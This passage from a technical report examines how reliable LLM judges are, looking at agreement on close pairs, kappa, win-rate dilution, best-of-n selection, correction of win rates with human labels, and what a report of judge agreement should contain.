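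The judges' shared preferences help explain why the vote fell short, since adding votes together strengthens a preference that nearly every judge has. All eight judges liked labelled advertisements best after the answer, and seven liked unlabelled ones best there too. People agreed about labelled advertisements but preferred unlabelled ones late in the answer.

Both judges in *ReFigBench*, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, also gave Claude Opus 4.6's slides a higher average score when they were made with the method that people liked less. *ReFigBench* added Qwen to check whether GPT-5.4 favoured models from its own family. This was a good check for that bias, but it couldn't reveal one that came from the scoring instructions, because both judges used the same ones.

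Training on human preferences can correct a shared bias because it adds information about what people chose. After this training, Qwen3-8B gave better verdicts on all kinds of pairs rather than withholding the doubtful ones. But the same people supplied the training preferences and the test labels, and the advertisements appeared in the same four positions, so the gain may not carry over to other raters or tasks.

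Trained judges also vary in consistency. Feng and colleagues tested six on SAGE's hard pairs, and five flipped less often than their base models. One 7-billion-parameter judge flipped on 52.8% of pairs, compared with 81.5% for its base model. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, flipped more often than its base model, on 75.7% of pairs compared with 68.7%. The researchers attribute this increase to biases in the training data, which a judge can learn along with useful preferences. Even the best of the six flipped on 44.0% of pairs, far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training as a judge.

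Training can raise agreement only so far on pairs that divide people, because no verdict can match votes on both sides. Even Meta's Llama 2 reward models, which learned from the same kind of human choices, did little better than chance when the annotator was unsure. Human disagreement may also partly explain Qwen3-8B's 50% to 56% on advertisements. *LLMAdBench* shows that people's average preferences are stable across random halves of the data, but it doesn't show how often two people would give the same verdict on one pair, so it can't show how much the judge could still improve.

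## How does the fall affect reported agreement and model comparisons?

A judge's overall agreement rate depends heavily on how many close pairs the test set contains. In *ReFigBench*, GPT-5.4 agreed with 72.4% of decisive human votes, but 42% of those votes were on pairs of slides that the judge had scored at least 10 points apart. The table applies the judge's agreement rate in each group to the study's mix of pairs and to an invented mix with more close pairs.

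| Difference between the judge's two scores | Agreement | Share of votes in the study | Share in a closer mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 46.7% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 to less than 5 points | 58.2% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 to less than 10 points | 70.2% | 27% | 20% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 42% | 10% |
| Overall agreement | | 72.4% | 58.9% |

The overall rate drops by 13.5 points even though the judge is as reliable as before within each group. A judge that beat GPT-5.4 by five points in every group would still score only 63.9% on the closer mix, so a better judge can get a worse result. We can't compare average agreement rates from two studies unless we know how large the quality gaps were in each, measured independently of both judges.

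Adding easy pairs raises reported agreement. Landesberg had GPT-5 score five responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Four came from similar Llama models and the fifth was deliberately bad. Each response also had a reference score from an existing dataset. Among the four similar responses, GPT-5's scores and the reference scores ranked the same response higher in 67.6% of pairs, excluding ties. Including the bad response raised this to 88.2%.

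Excluding ties gave more weight to the easy pairs, which are those that include the bad response. They are four of the ten possible pairs for each prompt, but GPT-5 tied about two thirds of the pairs of similar responses, so the easy pairs made up roughly two thirds of those that remained.

### Raw agreement and kappa on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement and kappa for their 21 judges on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench, the one with objectively correct labels. The last column gives the expected difference between raw agreement and kappa, calculated from the average raw rate as if chance agreement were 50%.

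| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average difference | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 points | 17 points |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 points | 21 points |
| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 points | 9 points |

When chance agreement is 50%, a raw agreement rate of $p_o$ gives a kappa of $2p_o - 1$, which is lower by $1 - p_o$. This correction for chance accounts for most of the difference between raw agreement and kappa on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but less than half of it on MT-Bench, where kappa probably includes the human ties that the raw rate leaves out.

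Norman and colleagues recommend using kappa as the main measure of a judge's reliability. But kappa also depends on the mix of pairs. Assuming 50% chance agreement, GPT-5.4's kappa in *ReFigBench* would be about 0.45 for the study's own mix and 0.18 for the mix with pairs closer in quality.

A test set with many close pairs also makes good and poor judges look alike. Suppose two judges pick the majority choice with probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, on pairs where the vote share is a distance $d$ from an even split. Their agreement rates with individual humans then differ by

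$$2(a_1 - a_2)\,d$$

If one judge picks the response most people prefer with probability 0.9 and another does so with probability 0.7, their rates of agreement with a randomly chosen person differ by 16 percentage points on pairs that split people 90 to 10, but by only 2 points on pairs that split them 55 to 45.

This may help explain why the improvement in newer judges barely shows on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Neighbouring judges in the MT-Bench ranking differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, so a tiny change can move a judge several places.

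Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Some of that drop may reflect a real difference between two skills, since a judge can be good at predicting which response people will like but bad at finding errors. A high rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on another.

### Why model rankings can survive weak verdicts

A judge that often gets individual pairs wrong can still rank models correctly, because errors that favour neither model cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's in 60% of comparisons, and a judge picks the response they prefer 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge picks A in

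$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

of comparisons. The better model still comes out ahead, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 2.

A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons are needed for the expected result to be two standard errors above 50% when the true win rate is 60%.

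| How often the judge picks the preferred response | Win rate it reports | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 100 |
| 90% | 58% | 156 |
| 80% | 56% | 278 |
| 70% | 54% | 625 |
| 60% | 52% | 2,500 |
| 55% | 51% | 10,000 |

Even with 2,500 comparisons, the measured win rate would exceed 50% by more than two standard errors only about half the time. Raising the chance of detecting the lead to 80% takes roughly twice as many. AI verdicts are cheap enough to make this practical if the developer has enough different prompts. Judging the same 80 MT-Bench questions repeatedly wouldn't provide 2,500 independent comparisons.

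*ReFigBench* shows how well averaging can work. Its judge did no better than chance on the closest slides, yet its average scores for the ten configurations correlated at 0.958 with their Elo ratings from human votes. The judge and the annotators put 42 of the 45 pairs of configurations in the same order. Each average covered 1,000 slides, so a random error of 3 to 4 points per slide shrank to about 0.1 points, while the averages spanned 16 points.

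The correlation of 0.958 is so high partly because the configurations form two groups. People rated all four GPT-5.5 configurations at least 281 Elo points above the other six, and the judge also scored them higher. The correlation is about 0.75 within the GPT-5.5 group and about 0.80 within the other six. These figures come from very few configurations, but they suggest that the judge is worse at separating models of similar quality than the overall correlation implies.

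The judge also reversed the order of two GPT-5.5 configurations that people had placed 83 Elo points apart, a gap at which the better one would win about 62% of the time. In the other two reversals, the judge swapped the order of the two methods used by Claude Opus 4.6 and of the two used by MiMo-v2.5, a model from Xiaomi.

### Errors that don't average out

If a judge is biased towards one model's style, collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias and makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. For example, if two models are equally good, the judge might still prefer one model's responses 55% of the time because of their style. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a percentage point, so that model's win rate is ten standard errors above 50%.

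The weight given to editability in *ReFigBench* causes a similar lasting error. Without editability in the total score, the two methods would be about level for both Claude and MiMo. That would match the human ratings for Claude, but with MiMo people preferred the more specialised method by 40 Elo points.

This problem barely affects the correlation with human ratings, which would rise only from 0.958 to 0.973 without the editability points. The correlation mostly reflects the large differences between models, so a developer choosing between two methods for one model needs to check that particular comparison.

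The fall in agreement on close pairs can also distort a win rate without any preference for a style. Suppose each model wins half the comparisons, but A's wins are clear and B's are narrow. If the judge is right 80% of the time when A is better and 60% when B is better, it picks A in

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 60\%$$

of comparisons. A developer might reasonably prefer A because it wins by more, but people would still have voted for each model equally often.

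Errors on close pairs usually harm a ranking less than errors on clear ones, as Brocai and Becker found in their simulations. But they can still put two models in the wrong order if the models win by different margins.

### Choosing among similar responses

In best-of-n selection, a system generates n responses to a prompt and shows the user the one that a judge scores highest. The judge's errors on different prompts can't cancel out for the user, who sees only the response chosen for their own prompt.

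Landesberg tested this with the four similar responses to each of the 5,000 prompts. Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. GPT-5 found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The reference scores are not new human votes, so the test doesn't directly measure how often GPT-5 would pick the response that users prefer.

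The overall correlation is misleading because it combines agreement about which prompts get higher scores with agreement about which responses to the same prompt are better. A judge might give 90 to every response to an easy prompt and 60 to every response to a hard one. If the reference scores also tend to be higher on easy prompts, the correlation will be high even though the judge's scores can't be used to choose between responses to either prompt.

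To measure correlation within prompts, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and compared what was left. The result was 0.27. The two kinds of agreement combine as follows:

$$r = \sqrt{B_J B_R}\; r_{\text{across}} + \sqrt{W_J W_R}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $B_J$ and $B_R$ are the shares of the variance in the judge's and reference scores that lie between prompts, and $W_J$ and $W_R$ are the shares within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement within prompts therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had been unable to distinguish responses to the same prompt, the correlation would still have been 0.41. Perfect agreement within prompts would have raised it only to 0.63.

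The overall and within-prompt correlations are closer when most of the variation is within prompts. On 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 responses marked right or wrong, 70% of the variance in the reference labels was within prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. Selection achieved 30% of the possible improvement, more than on the Chatbot Arena prompts, although the overall correlation was lower.

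Weak selection is partly due to the judge, since other judges did better or worse. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement, compared with 0.23 and 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. All five judges in this test had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

An AI judge is less accurate on responses of similar quality even when it compares them directly. In a separate test of direct comparisons, GPT-5's accuracy was 66.3% on pairs with a small difference in reference scores and 94.1% on pairs with a large one. As with gold rewards, the reference scores are fixed, so human disagreement can't have caused this fall, but errors in the scores could have.

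Direct comparison greatly improved selection between two responses but did not always help with four. On 100 prompts with four responses each, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement when it compared every pair and 26.2% when it scored each response separately. Separate scoring also did better in a 40-prompt test with GPT-5.

Choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses does the user little harm, so achieving only a low share of the possible improvement may be a small loss. The greater risk is that a judge gives two responses similar scores when one is much better. A developer might try to limit this risk by sending prompts to a more reliable evaluator when the top two scores are close.

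That strategy worked barely better than choosing prompts at random. At least two responses tied for GPT-5's highest score on 99% of a 500-prompt sample, so the margin was almost useless for identifying which prompts needed checking. Landesberg then asked the judge to give a range for each score. Checking the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the extra benefit of an ideal choice of prompts, compared with 5% for the narrowest margins.

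### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a small human-labelled sample to correct a judge's win rate. People and the judge both evaluate the sample, which gives two error rates. Let $q_A$ be the probability that the judge picks model A when people prefer A, and $q_B$ the probability that it picks B when they prefer B. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks A, the corrected win rate is

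$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}$$

For the judge that is right 60% of the time and reports a 52% win rate, the formula gives a corrected win rate of (0.52 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.6 − 1), or 60%. It also corrects for a judge's preference for one model, because it allows the two error rates to differ.

The correction does not make a weak judge more informative. Dividing by 0.2 magnifies the random error in $\hat{p}$ five times and its variance 25 times. The error rates are also uncertain because they come from a limited number of human labels. With an unlimited number of judge verdicts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

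$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{(1-\theta)^2\, q_B(1-q_B)/m_B + \theta^2\, q_A(1-q_A)/m_A}{(q_A + q_B - 1)^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the true win rate and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of human labels favouring each model. Suppose the true win rate is 60% and there are 100 labels of each kind. A judge that is right 60% of the time gives a corrected rate with an error of about 35 points either way at 95% confidence. A judge that is right 90% of the time brings this down to 5 points. Ignoring the judge and counting 200 randomly sampled human votes would give an error of about 7 points.

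The analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that a judge that is equally accurate for both models must be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to beat counting the same number of human votes. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it. On close pairs, where judges often agree with people only slightly more than half the time, a developer would usually learn more by counting the human votes directly.

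Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena. They used a random 10% of the human-labelled pairs to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates, applied the correction to the other 90%, and repeated this 100 times. The average bias fell for all six models. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

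The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the human-labelled sample and in the comparisons being corrected. The share of wins can differ between the two, which is an advantage over several other methods. But the error rates will differ if one set has more close pairs. The Chatbot Arena test randomly split one pool of comparisons, so both sets had nearly the same share of close pairs, and the test doesn't show how well the correction works when those shares differ.

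Suppose the developer wants the win rate on close pairs, on which the judge is right 60% of the time, but the human-labelled sample contains mostly clear pairs, on which it is right 85% of the time. If the true win rate on the close pairs is 60%, the judge's verdicts give 52%, and the correction raises that only to 53%. The error is larger in the opposite case, when the sample contains close pairs and the developer applies the correction to clear ones. If the true win rate is again 60%, the verdicts give 57% and the correction raises that to 85%.

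A developer can avoid this by drawing the labelled sample from the same close pairs, or by estimating error rates separately for different quality gaps. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar extension for other features that affect the judge, such as response length. Both approaches need enough human labels on the close pairs, where the correction is least precise.

### What should a report of judge agreement contain?

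Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks for developers to run before using a judge. Developers should report kappa alongside raw agreement, test both response orders, repeat the evaluation at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They should also check for position bias before treating a judge's consistency as a sign of reliability. Qwen 3 8B, for example, gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a repeat reliability of 0.992, but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

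These checks don't include sorting the results by quality gap, so a judge could pass them and still be close to guessing on close pairs. A report that allows readers to judge that risk would also contain:

- The agreement rate and number of pairs at each level of the quality gap, with the measure used to sort them. Readers could then reweight the results to match their own mix of pairs. A measure that doesn't rely on the judge's scores is preferable.
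- Human-human agreement at each level, calculated with the same tie rule and against the same kind of human label.
- The number of human ties, judge ties and order-dependent verdicts, and the agreement rate with and without them.
- Confidence intervals that treat all votes on the same prompt as a group, because those votes are not independent. Both *ReFigBench* and Landesberg calculate intervals this way.
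- A test of the decision the judge will inform. For ranking models, this means checking whether the judge and people agree on the order of models with similar ratings. For best-of-n selection, it means reporting the correlation within prompts, the share of tied scores and the improvement over random choice, using responses as similar as those the system will actually generate.
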